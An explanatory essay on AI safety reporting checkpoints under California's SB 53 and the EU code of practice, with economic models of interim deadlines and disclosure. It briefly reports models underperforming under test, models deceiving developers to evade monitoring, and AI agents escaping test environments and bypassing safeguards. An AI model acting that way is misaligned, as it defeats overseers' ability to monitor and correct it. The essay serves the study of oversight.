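# Interim reporting deadlines and AI safety evaluations: do mandated checkpoints make developers disclose what they would withhold?

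## What a reporting checkpoint is and how a developer can withhold results

A reporting checkpoint is a point in the development of an artificial intelligence (AI) model when the developer, the company training the model, must report the results of its safety tests to a public oversight body, such as the European Union's AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services. The checkpoint can be a date or an event, such as the start of a new training stage. California and New York require checkpoints by law for developers of the most powerful models, and an EU code of practice contains similar ones. The rules exist because developers know much more about their models than governments do and may prefer to withhold some of that information.

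Economists study a simpler form of the problem, in which someone runs a project in stages, knows privately how the first stage is going, and would rather not admit that it is going badly. Completing the first stage is the milestone, and the fixed date for reporting whether it is complete is the interim deadline. In some models, this deadline leads the person to disclose bad news they would otherwise withhold. Whether a similar deadline would work on an AI developer depends on what safety tests produce, who sees the results, and how easily the developer can withhold them.

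### What a safety evaluation produces and who sees it

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous capability or tendency, or whether its safeguards hold. Some evaluations are fixed sets of tasks that a computer scores. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or automated systems attack an AI system to find its weak points (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). To learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer might ask it several hundred laboratory questions, have experts grade the answers, and then repeat the test on a version that hasn't been trained to refuse.

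An exercise like that produces transcripts, scores, a judgement about whether the scores cross a danger threshold, and a decision to continue, add safeguards or stop. A report can draw on any of these. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls for summaries of developers' risk assessments. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for all relevant results plus at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Readers who have the samples can start to check the scores, while those who have only a summary must trust it.

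Economic theory often assumes a verifiable report, whose content the recipient can check, so the sender can omit things but cannot invent them. AI reporting only approximates this. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found no mechanism in the state's law for checking whether a developer's summary matches what happens inside the company. A developer could therefore lie, but leaving something out is easier and legally safer.

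Even if a developer reports completely and honestly at a checkpoint, the oversight body learns at most what the developer knows, and that knowledge is limited. Evaluations before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in the real world, according to Bengio and colleagues, and experiments have found models performing worse under test than elsewhere.

The staff who ran a test and their executives see the result first, and someone inside the company chooses what to pass on at every step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the procedure at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy decide whether to deploy a model, then share the decision and the underlying capability report with the board and a separate governance body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before going ahead.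 Other staff receive redacted summaries, and the public receives key information without the sensitive details. The policy also commits the company to sharing results with government entities.

Once a model is on sale, an oversight body can also learn about it from user complaints, outside research, press coverage and rivals' analysis. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release, produces none of these signals. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where on-site inspectors have live access to monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing. A legal power to demand documents is of limited help, because officials cannot request test scores for a model they have never heard of. Leading companies have internal systems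 more capable than any they offer the public.

### Four kinds of duty to report

The simplest reporting duty is to submit a report by a set date. California's law requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. A set date requires the developer to report whether or not the results are good, but models do not change on a quarterly schedule. Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day through February. By March, the assessment may no longer match the system.

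A report can instead be tied to a point in development rather than a date, for instance when training has used a set amount of computing power, or when employees first get to use the model for real work. Someone has to define that point, and so far developers mostly define it themselves. Under the EU code, developers run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify, but the detailed report of results is due only when the model goes on the market. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers report benchmark scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

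Another checkpoint is the report due at release, which California and the EU both require. It is the easiest duty to police because a release is public. But the report comes late, since a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. A model that the company keeps for itself may also move gradually from experiment to daily reliance without anything that looks like a launch.

A developer owes an incident report only after something has gone wrong. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes a state reporting portal that accepts incident reports and periodic risk summaries as separate submissions. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers, among other things, a model that deceives its developer to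 get around monitoring, but it excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to provoke. A developer could therefore collect many alarming test results, none of which had hurt anyone, and never owe an incident report. For this reason, incident reports are not checkpoints, but reports due on a date, at a point in development or at release are.

### Four ways of withholding

Withholding means keeping a result from the oversight body. A developer can do this by not reporting the result, reporting it late, defining reportable results narrowly, or not running the test. Suppose a developer is training a model called Heron, which by March could give a novice real help in making a pathogen. The developer must submit a risk summary by March 31 and hopes to release Heron in June.

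The obvious way to withhold a result is to leave it out of the report. The developer could test Heron in March, see the alarming score, and file a summary that discusses only cyberattacks. It could also delay, which looks more respectable, by labeling the March score preliminary, repeating the test all spring, and reporting the result in July, when Heron already has paying customers. It could decide that only a review signed by its risk committee counts as an "assessment", and never send the March score to the committee. Or, if it suspects what a biology evaluation of Heron would show, it could leave that evaluation off the spring schedule.

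These ways of withholding results differ greatly in what an investigator could later find. After silence or delay, the dated score remains in the company's files, and an auditor or a disgruntled employee can produce it. A narrow definition leaves the score too, but the company can argue that the law didn't require it to report that score. Developers have a lot of room to make such arguments. Kwon and Casper note that California's law does not define what it means to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and that developers decide which changes to a model are big enough to require a new disclosure. A series of small changes, each immaterial on its own, can add up to a different model that nobody has reported.

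A test that was never run is the worst case for a reporting scheme because it leaves no record. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists failing to run relevant tests among the ways a company could hold back on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, along with failing to report key results, making only a minimal effort to draw out what the model can do, and giving outside testers a weaker version. A developer that tested Heron for one afternoon with lazy prompts could report a reassuring score without saying anything false.

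A developer can do all of this in good faith. Engineers do repeat tests that give surprising results, and a committee may have sensible reasons for reviewing only finished work. Outsiders may be unable to tell a careful developer from an evasive one for months.

### Why a developer might withhold, and why it might not

The most immediate reason to withhold a bad result is to protect the release date, since the result can lead to more testing, new safeguards or a postponed launch. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company which delays a model for further tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The developer bears the full cost of the delay, while many of the possible harms from the model would fall on people outside the company.

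Liability also gives developers a reason to withhold results, because a report showing that a developer knew of a danger is useful evidence for anyone who later sues. The result itself may also create a legal problem. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of a model that can infer classified nuclear information, where the people who prompted it might face criminal penalties under American secrecy laws. It describes a "reporting gap" in which such disincentives, including the fear of leaks, keep evaluation results from reaching the government.

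Leaked details about an internal model can help rivals by revealing a new training run well before release or showing them a use for AI that they had not thought of, as Charnock and colleagues explain. Developers also have a less selfish reason to worry about leaks. Scores on dangerous-capability tests tend to track a model's general ability, so *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that a competitor who sees them may learn that it is falling behind and cut safety work to catch up. One remedy it mentions is to report only when a model passes a danger threshold. This would limit what rivals learn, but it would also give the developer a strong incentive to find that its model falls just short.

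Reputation is the remaining reason. A developer that admits its models work for long stretches with little human supervision may attract critics and regulators.

A confidential channel weakens some of these motives more than others. California exempts the risk summaries from its public records law, which should ease fears about rivals and the press if officials keep the documents secure. The exemption does not reassure a developer who is worried about the official reading the summary. Charnock and colleagues concede that limiting publication to high-level summaries reduces public embarrassment but cannot remove the risk that a regulator finds the company's practices troubling.

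Developers also have reasons to disclose results. Disclosure builds trust with governments and customers, and a company may want to be seen as the best in its class, especially when competitors are publicizing their own precautions. Outside reviewers sometimes find flaws that the company missed. A company also can't handle some dangers alone. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a new cyber or biological capability, where national security experts who receive a report could propose further evaluations or other measures. Developers sometimes disclose worrying results voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it reported a leap in the hacking ability of its then unreleased Mythos model.

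A duty to report adds little but paperwork if developers already volunteer much of what matters. But developers choose which results to volunteer, and the main worry is that they will withhold a bad score that arrives shortly before a lucrative release.

### When a checkpoint extracts information

A checkpoint extracts information only if it causes the oversight body to learn something it would otherwise have missed, or to learn in time to act on something it would otherwise have learned too late. This is a comparison with what would have happened without the checkpoint, which nobody observes directly.

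Suppose the developer reports Heron's biology score on March 31. If it would otherwise have withheld the score, the checkpoint caused the disclosure. If it had already told the oversight body in early March, the report adds nothing. If it would have published the score at release in June, the oversight body learns it about ten weeks earlier. The extra time is useful if the body has staff who can understand the score and some power to ask for more tests or warn other agencies, but not if nobody reads the report. A checkpoint can also reduce what the oversight body learns, if the deadline persuades the developer to skip a biology test that it would otherwise have run and published. The number of reports filed is therefore weak evidence of whether checkpoints increase or reduce disclosure.

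People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some think governments should compel reports on a schedule. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends an approach in which developers, who hold much of the expertise, must disclose the evidence behind their safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. Others would not compel disclosure. They argue that developers with good results will publish them anyway and outsiders will take silence for bad news, which economists call unraveling. They also argue that a duty to report gives developers a reason to test less. Still others would rely on direct access to the model instead of the developer's account. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how independent testers could eventually examine the model during and after training.

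## How a deadline for the first stage changes what is disclosed

The idea that a fixed date can bring out bad news is clearest in a model of venture finance. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) describes a startup that wants its funding to last and an investor who wants a finished product. In the running example, the product is a quantum computer and the milestone is a working prototype, and only the startup can see whether it has one. The paper derives the conditions under which the startup would promise in advance to admit, on a set day, that it has no prototype, knowing that the admission will end its funding.

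### A project that only one side can see

An agent runs the project and a funder pays for it. The work has two consecutive stages. While the funder keeps paying, each stage finishes at a Poisson rate λ, which means that in any short interval dt the current stage has a chance λdt of finishing, however long the agent has already spent on it. A stage therefore takes 1/λ on average. After a time t, the agent has finished nothing with probability e^(−λt), only the first stage with probability λt·e^(−λt), and the whole project with the remaining probability.

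The funder pays c per unit of time and collects a prize v if the second stage finishes before a final deadline T. Neither side controls T, which could be the date when a rival's product is due on the market. The funder may stop at any moment but cannot restart. The agent lives on the funding and, in the basic version, gets no share of the prize, so the agent wants the payments to continue for as long as possible. Senkov measures the project's appeal to the funder with a cost-benefit ratio:

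κ = c/(vλ)

This is the cost of funding one stage of average length, divided by the prize. A low κ means a promising project.

At the start, neither the agent nor the funder knows how the work will go. The agent announces a rule for what to report and when and, by assumption, must follow it. The funder then decides whether to start paying and, at every moment after that, whether to continue. The agent's rule may include silence or delay, but the agent cannot fake evidence because the legal penalties are too severe.

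Senkov assumes that the funder cannot insist on other terms or send in a monitor, and defends this by pointing to markets where many investors compete for a few startups and where experts who could inspect a laboratory are scarce. The paper also notes that an agent can refuse access by arguing that a leak would endanger the technology, as the blood-testing company Theranos did with its investors.

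### Why the agent would rather report only good news

If the funder learns that the project is finished, it can take the prize and stop paying. If it learns that the milestone is still missing when time is running short, it can abandon a project that will probably miss T. Either disclosure saves the funder money, but how much the agent loses differs greatly between the two.

Every payment the funder makes goes to the agent, so the agent's expected income equals the expected prize (the chance of success times v) minus the funder's expected profit. The agent does best by keeping the chance of success as high as possible and leaving the funder just enough profit to take part. Reporting that the work is complete doesn't change the chance of success, but reporting that a milestone has not been reached lowers it, because the funder then stops even though both stages might still have finished in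 time. The agent will therefore not report a missing milestone if reporting completion alone is enough to persuade the funder.

Senkov's main result, Proposition 1, gives the agent's best reporting rule for four ranges of κ, from lowest to highest. When the project is very promising, the funder would keep paying until T without any reports, so the agent reports nothing. When it is somewhat less promising, the agent promises to report completion, but with a delay that shrinks as the project becomes less attractive. Beyond a certain κ, even a promise to report completion immediately is not enough to persuade the funder to start, so the agent adds an interim deadline to that promise. If the first stage is unfinished on that date, the funder stops. When κ is higher still, the funder would refuse to invest even if it could observe all the work, so no reporting rule can persuade it to start.

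The cut-off at which bad news enters comes from a break-even calculation. Suppose the agent reports completion promptly and nothing else. The funder then pays until the project finishes or T arrives, whichever is sooner. The funder breaks even when the expected prize equals the expected cost, which happens at

κ = (e^(λT) − 1 − λT) / (2e^(λT) − 2 − λT).

Above this value, the agent has no more good news to offer, so the only useful thing left to report is a missed milestone. Reporting that the first stage is complete would never lead the funder to stop, because by then both sides want to continue.

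The agent also does better by announcing one definite date than by leaving the date to chance. A later interim deadline helps the agent, because the milestone is more likely to have been reached by then and less funding is left to lose. But each further postponement helps less than the one before, so the agent prefers the average of an early and a late date to a gamble between them. The funder also dislikes the gamble, so a definite date lets the agent push the deadline later without losing the funder.

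These results hold even if the agent cares about more than the money. Senkov lets the agent take a share of the prize, varies how much the agent enjoys the funding, and discounts future payments. An agent who wants only the project's success still avoids an interim deadline whenever good news is enough, because the funder pays for the extra attempts.

### Who chooses the date

The agent, rather than the funder, proposes the interim deadline and commits to it, to win funding it would otherwise never receive. The agent sets the deadline as late as possible, at the point where the funder's expected profit is exactly zero.

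A funder who could dictate the terms would choose an earlier date, and the reasoning behind that date is simple. Suppose the first stage has just finished at time t. The funder will now pay until the second stage finishes or T arrives, and the expected profit from doing so is

(v − c/λ)(1 − e^(−λ(T−t))).

This amount falls toward zero as T approaches. While the first stage is unfinished, paying for another instant dt costs c·dt and buys a chance λdt of obtaining that profit. The funder should continue until the two are equal. Solving for the date gives

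S = T + (1/λ) ln((1−2κ)/(1−κ)).

The funder stops paying at S if the milestone is incomplete, and otherwise continues until the project finishes or T arrives. A legally required checkpoint is more like this case, where the recipient of the disclosure sets the terms, than like the agent's voluntary offer.

Senkov derives S by supposing that the funder sees everything at every moment. But the funder would act only on the news that the project is finished and on the state of the first stage on date S. Within the model, one report on the milestone at S is therefore worth as much to the funder as continuous observation. This holds only if the funder knows λ, v and T in advance, because S can't be calculated without them.

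The agent's own date has no equally neat formula. It is the positive solution of

λS = γ(1 − e^(−λS)), where γ = e^(λT)(1−2κ)/(1−κ),

and it is always later than the funder's date. Just above the cut-off where bad news enters, the agent's interim deadline falls almost at T itself and gives the funder next to nothing. As the project gets worse, the agent has to move the date forward, and it meets the funder's date only at the point where the funder is about to walk away altogether.

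### A two-year example

Suppose each stage takes a year on average (λ = 1), the final deadline is two years away (T = 2), and the prize is 100, so κ = 0.43 means funding of 43 a year. If funding never stops early, both stages finish in time with probability 0.594. If the agent promptly reports completion and discloses nothing else, funding lasts 1.459 years on average. The highest κ at which the agent can get funding this way is therefore 0.594/1.459 = 0.407. Nobody invests if κ is above 0.464.

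| κ | What the agent offers | Date a funder who dictates terms would set for the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No reports, and funding for the full two years | 1.59 years |
| 0.35 | News of completion only, starting at 1.40 years | 1.23 years |
| 0.43 | Prompt news of completion, plus an interim deadline at 1.34 years | 0.60 years |
| 0.45 | Prompt news of completion, plus an interim deadline at 0.62 years | 0.30 years |
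| 0.47 | Nothing, since the funder will not invest | None |

At κ = 0.43, the funder would expect to lose about 3 if the agent disclosed only good news. To make up this loss, the agent promises to reveal at 1.34 years whether the first stage is complete. There is about a 26% chance, e^(−1.34), that it isn't. In that case only 0.66 years remain, the chance of finishing both stages has dropped to 14%, and continuing would cost the funder an expected 27 for an expected return of 14. The funder therefore stops, and the money saved raises its expected profit to zero.

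A funder who set the deadline would require the milestone by 0.60 years, and the agent would miss it about 55% of the time. This earlier deadline reveals bad news twice as often as the agent's deadline does, but it also ends many projects that would have recovered. The chance of eventual success falls from 56% under the agent's deadline to 37% under the funder's, and the average length of funding falls from 1.29 years to 0.82. The funder's expected profit is only about 1.7 on a prize of 100.

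The more promising project, with κ = 0.35, is more troubling for anyone who relies on voluntary disclosure. If the agent reported completion promptly, the funder would have an expected profit of about 8. The agent takes all of that profit by saying nothing for the first 1.40 years, by which time there is a 41% chance that the project is already finished and the funder is paying for nothing. The agent offers no interim deadline. A funder in control would set one at about 1.23 years and would learn 29% of the time that the first stage had not been completed by then.

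In this model, only agents who would otherwise struggle to get funding volunteer bad news. Agents whose projects attract money anyway disclose nothing about the first stage, and an externally imposed deadline would change what they reveal.

### When the funder cannot check the report

The agent in Senkov's model can stay silent but cannot lie, whereas in many projects the agent can do both. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) cites a 2006 survey of software practitioners in which 86% said they had come across false reports, most often about estimates and project status. In the paper's model, the funder writes the contract and, like everyone else, can see when the project is finished. But only the agent knows whether the first stage is complete, and the funder has no way to verify it.

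The agent also faces a different temptation, which is to secretly divert the funding. It can do this at any moment, gaining φ per unit of time while the project makes no progress. Both sides know that the project is sound, and no outside date limits it, so a funder with a loyal agent would pay until the work was done. Deadlines exist in this model only because an agent with unlimited time would need very large rewards to keep working.

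A single final deadline works for a one-stage project, but in a two-stage project, an agent who hasn't finished the first stage as the deadline nears will "run out of steam", as Green and Taylor put it. Suppose each stage takes a year on average and a month is left. The chance of finishing both stages in that month is about one in 300, so the agent may as well divert the funds. More generally, as the remaining time Δ shrinks, the chance of two breakthroughs shrinks in proportion to Δ², while the gain from diverting funds shrinks only in proportion to Δ.

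Setting a hard cut-off for the first stage just before the agent would give up leads to a false report that would not otherwise occur, because the funder can't see progress. An agent with nothing to show will claim a breakthrough shortly before the cut-off and divert the funding until the final deadline. The cut-off would help if the funder could see progress.

The funder could restore honesty by paying a severance of φΔ to an agent who admits to having made no progress. This equals what the agent would earn by lying, so the agent has no reason to lie, and the funder saves the difference between the funding and the severance. But the funder also abandons a sound project, and Green and Taylor find a better contract.

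In that contract, the funder guarantees the money up to a soft deadline and needs no reports before it. On that date, the agent says whether the first stage is complete. An agent who says yes gets a fairly short, hard deadline for finishing the project, while one who says no goes on probation, during which the funder may cancel the project at random, at a constant rate. If the agent reports a breakthrough during probation, the risk of random cancellation ends and the agent gets the same short period to finish.

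The contract is set up so that an agent with no progress gains nothing by lying. An agent who falsely says yes can divert funds for the short final period, L, and gain φL. An agent who says no goes on probation, with a cancellation rate of 1/L, so that probation without a breakthrough would also last L on average. The contract sets the reward for success so that honest work is worth as much as diverting. An agent who has finished the first stage strictly prefers to tell the truth, because a short period is probably enough for the one remaining stage and probation would put a half-finished project at risk.

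In a cheaper project than the previous one, the prize is 100, funding is 10 a year, each stage takes a year on average, and the agent can pocket 5 a year by diverting funds. Green and Taylor's formulas give a soft deadline of about 2.9 years and a final period of about 16 months. About 5% of agents reach the soft deadline without finishing the first stage. They then face a cancellation risk of about 6% a month, and 43% of them lose the project before finishing that stage. Overall, the project succeeds about 93% of the time.

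In Green and Taylor's model, as in Senkov's, the report is due on a fixed date, but the consequence of bad news is uncertain. If admitting failure brought a certain and severe penalty, nobody would admit it. Green and Taylor compare this to how research agencies handle late progress reports. The US National Science Foundation, for instance, reserves the right to withhold future payments without saying that it will. They know of no agency that openly cancels grants at random, so the analogy does not test the theory.

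They also find that the funder does better if the agent must do a little paperwork to formally report progress, even when a false report takes as much paperwork as a true one. An agent who wants to lie at the soft deadline always has to do the paperwork, while an agent who is making real progress will often finish the project before having to file anything. Heavy paperwork makes the funder worse off, because the funder has to compensate honest agents for it.

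Another of their results is relevant to agents who would rather not know whether they have completed the first stage. The funder does strictly worse if nobody, including the agent, can observe that stage. An agent who might already have completed it has a reason to continue, so ignorance makes it easier to keep the agent working. But the funder can no longer tell which projects to cancel, and that loss outweighs the gain.

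### When silence is bad news in itself

In both models so far, the agent and the funder know that the project can succeed. *Disclosure in Multistage Projects* (Ali, 2019) drops that assumption. The project may be good or bad, nobody knows which at the start, and only a good project can produce a success. The project needs two successes to finish. Only the agent sees the first one, and the funder pays a cost in every period until the project ends or the funder quits.

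A first success now proves that the project is good, which gives the agent a reason to promise to announce it immediately, but every period without an announcement then counts against the project. In Ali's example, both sides initially think the project is 80% likely to be good, and a good project has a 30% chance of a success in each period. After five periods without an announcement, a funder who was promised prompt reports is only about 40% confident that the project is good. A funder who receives no reports and knows only that the project is unfinished still puts it at 68%, since one success may have occurred in secret.

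The agent, who wants the work to continue indefinitely, therefore prefers to speak later. One option is what Ali calls a promise policy, in which the agent says nothing until a stated date and then reveals some or all of what has happened. The alternative is an indifference policy, in which the agent stays silent until the funder is about to quit. After that, the agent always recommends continuing if a success has occurred. If none has, it sometimes recommends quitting, just often enough to keep a recommendation to continue believable.

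Which policy is better for the agent depends on how likely a good project is to succeed in each period. In one of Ali's examples, where that chance is 40%, the funder will stay for eight periods without any news. A promise to reveal everything can extend this by only one period, so the agent does better with the indifference policy. When the chance is 35%, the same promise adds three periods and is the better choice. If a good project takes longer to succeed, a lack of results is weaker evidence that the project is bad, so the funder is willing to wait longer for the truth.

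Ali's promise policy resembles an interim deadline, but the agent uses the date to delay disclosure. A fixed date gets the news to the funder sooner than silence would, but it also allows the agent to wait, and the funder would be better off hearing about the first stage as soon as it happened.

### What the mechanism needs

A deadline influences the agent only if missing it has a consequence. Senkov's funder doesn't promise to stop funding the project if the agent misses the milestone, and doesn't need to, because the final deadline T makes stopping in the funder's own interest by then. Without T, a milestone reached late would be worth as much as one reached early, and a funder who was willing to start would be willing to wait forever. According to an earlier version of the paper, the agent offers an interim deadline if and only if there is a hard final date and the project is sufficiently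 unattractive to the funder.

Green and Taylor's funder has a harder problem, because in the numerical example above, a project on probation is still worth an expected 25 to the funder when it is cancelled. Both sides would then gain by abandoning the contract and continuing the project, and an agent who foresees this has no reason to fear probation. Green and Taylor avoid this problem by assuming that the funder can fully commit to the contract, and they leave the case of weaker commitment to later work.

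The power to continue or terminate a project can motivate an agent even when the agent has no hidden news to disclose. In *Midterm Review* (2026), the review gives the funder some information about how hard the agent has worked. This is valuable because the funder can continue or terminate the project when money alone cannot provide enough incentive. A public authority that receives reports but has no influence over what follows would lack this way of motivating developers.

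The milestone must also be definite. In these models the first stage is either complete or not, and nobody can finish the second without it. If the contract leaves room for argument about what counts as a prototype, the agent can report success without lying, and the funder can no longer check the report. Where the milestone falls matters too. Green and Taylor show that the funder gains when the first stage is somewhat harder than the second, but loses if the difference is too large. A milestone very near the start or end leaves what is in effect a one-stage project, so the report adds little.

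Finally, something has to make the agent report truthfully at the deadline. In the example with κ = 0.43, an agent who admits to a missing milestone gives up an expected 0.63 years of further funding, worth about 27, so no agent would choose to admit it at that point. Senkov relies on a contract that fixes the terms of reporting before anyone knows the result. Proof can partly replace such a contract. If an agent who has a prototype can easily show it, a funder who sees none at the deadline can infer that the agent doesn't have one. Where neither a binding promise nor proof is available, the funder has to make honest reporting worthwhile for the agent, as Green and Taylor's contract does.

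*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) studies an agent who learns privately whether a project is any good and can hide the finding or invent one. In its model, hiding the finding is a key temptation, and delaying a report is much like hiding it. The agent must expect to earn more after a finding than would be necessary if hiding it were impossible. The best contract pays a bonus for success that depends only on when the success comes. The bonus rises during a research stage, then drops to a low, constant level for development. The finding still determines whether the agent keeps working, but pay need not depend on what the agent reports.

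## The case for mandated checkpoints

In Senkov's model, a startup admits a missed milestone only because it promised to do so before knowing the result. Supporters of mandated checkpoints want the law to impose the same commitment on AI developers. They include the state senator who wrote California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the drafters of the EU's code of practice, Carnegie Endowment researchers (in *Trust but Verify*), and a committee of the UK House of Commons. Their proposals differ but share much of their reasoning. Companies have results before release and report them unevenly. A fixed deadline stops a company from waiting for a convenient moment to report, and officials can notice when a compulsory report hasn't arrived.

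### What companies know before release

In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener based the case for SB 53 partly on what developers had already found. A working group convened by California's governor had concluded that the companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories". In the three months since its draft report, the group had seen growing evidence, much of it from the companies' own tests, that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that people could lose control of the models.

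SB 53, now law, relies on the companies to keep running such tests. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer that follows its framework therefore has an assessment on file by the time it makes either decision, and summarizing that assessment for the state should take little work.

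Events in 2026 gave supporters another reason to want reports before release. The UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), pointed to AI agents that had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. A model can evidently cause harm while its developer is still testing it, so a report on release day comes too late to prevent that harm. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including weak controls on internal use before release and no requirement for safety evidence before a model goes on sale.

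Developers also use unreleased models to build the next ones. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister that this was already happening and that there was evidence it was speeding up development. If so, a model may have large effects inside a company during the months when outsiders know least about it.

### Why voluntary reporting falls short

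Many developers already publish safety frameworks and test results. The California Legislature acknowledged this in its findings, but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. On the page that leads to its portal, Cal OES, the emergency services office that receives the reports, gives the same reason for making them compulsory. The Act gives no figures to support the Legislature's finding, so the finding shows what lawmakers believed rather than how uneven the reporting was.

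Wiener proposed to address this unevenness by turning the companies' voluntary promises into law to "establish a level playing field". Suppose two developers both learn in March that their newest models could help a novice make a pathogen. If only one tells the government, it alone faces questions and perhaps a delayed launch, while the other gains customers. Each therefore has a reason to wait, even if it would be willing to report if the other did too. Requiring both to report removes this disadvantage, but it does nothing about competitors the law doesn't cover.

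The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee raised the same worry when it called the largest developers to give evidence in the autumn of 2026. Its possible questions included what would stop competition from causing a race to the bottom in safety, and whether companies should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent testing (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

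Britain's AI Security Institute has become an internationally recognized center for testing, and the committee credits developers' voluntary cooperation with making that work possible. But the institute is not a regulator, and the committee judges that this cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that it will learn about incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

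Some developers seem to want rules too. On November 30, 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told members of Parliament that some people in the leading companies had said intervention was needed. He then proposed that developers should have to be transparent about what they know and report incidents quickly (transcript in Byrne, 2026). But a company can favor disclosure in general and still want to control a particular document. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, objected that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

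Support for compulsory reporting extends beyond people who want strict regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain why a reporting law might be a starting point. They say governments face an "evidence dilemma". Regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but harm may come while governments wait for proof. A reporting law lets them act while still learning, and later laws can be stricter or looser depending on the evidence it produces. On this view, a checkpoint can be useful even if the state only uses the first few reports to learn what a normal one looks like.

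The Carnegie writers know this system unusually well, but they also have a stake in its success. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the working group that first outlined "trust but verify" and has since moved to Anthropic. Another now works at the California office that receives the reports.

### A date fixed before the result

A developer that reports voluntarily can hold back a bad result until it has a good one to report with it. By then it may have retrained the model, added a safeguard or signed up customers. A fixed deadline removes that option, as long as the developer cannot move the deadline after seeing the result.

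With a strict three-month schedule, an assessment that a developer finishes the day after filing reaches the state about three months later. If the developer finishes it at a random point in the quarter, the average delay is six weeks. A company that uses and assesses a model internally for six months before selling it would have to file about two summaries during that time, compared with none under a rule that applied only at release.

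SB 53 is less strict than that, because the developer may replace the three months with "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies in writing. The law does not define "reasonable", and the developer does not need the state's approval. Some flexibility is sensible because models do not change on a quarterly schedule. It is compatible with the argument for checkpoints as long as the developer chooses its schedule before it knows the results.

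It is less clear whether the developer can change the schedule later. The sentence ends "with written updates, as appropriate", which could mean updates to the schedule or to the risk summaries. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, has told the state that it will report on March 31, then gets an alarming biology score in mid-March. If the phrase covers the schedule, the developer could write to say that it will now report in July. Even then, officials would have a letter moving the date that they could question, which they would not have without a schedule.

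The EU code instead lets developers that sign it define the trigger points for their lighter evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These can be based on time, development milestones, the computing power used to train the model or available when it runs, who has access to it, or what it can do in its surroundings, such as which tools it can use. The developer must give the AI Office the full, unredacted framework containing these choices within five business days of confirming it. The office therefore knows in advance when tests should take place, though it does not automatically receive the results at that time.

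### When a required report is missing

When reporting is voluntary, a company that sends nothing may have found nothing, may still be checking, or may be hiding something, and officials have no particular reason to ask which. Once a report is due, an official can tell that it is missing by checking a list of companies and dates, without knowing anything about the model.

In California, a large developer that fails to send a compliant document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the state does not have to prove that the missing document would have contained bad news.

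The duty is to summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that had carried out no assessment could argue that it had nothing to send. Another part of the law narrows this gap by requiring the developer to publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use. Failing to follow the framework is a violation. The state could therefore pursue the missing assessment instead of the missing summary, although it would need to show what the developer had committed to in its framework.

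SB 53 also lets some employees expose a missing or misleading report. Those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the state attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, and the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and share what they receive with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These provisions matter most when a summary arrives on time but leaves out the worst result, because checking the filing date would not reveal the omission.

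The public, however, cannot tell whether developers are submitting their internal-use summaries. Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly report with anonymized information about critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports, but the law requires no such report on the summaries. The law also requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but not the summaries, so the office would notice a missing summary only if someone there were keeping track.

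### What present rules require

California's law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers." These companies had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates, and have either trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations or begun training one they intend to take past that threshold. The duties can therefore apply before a model is finished.

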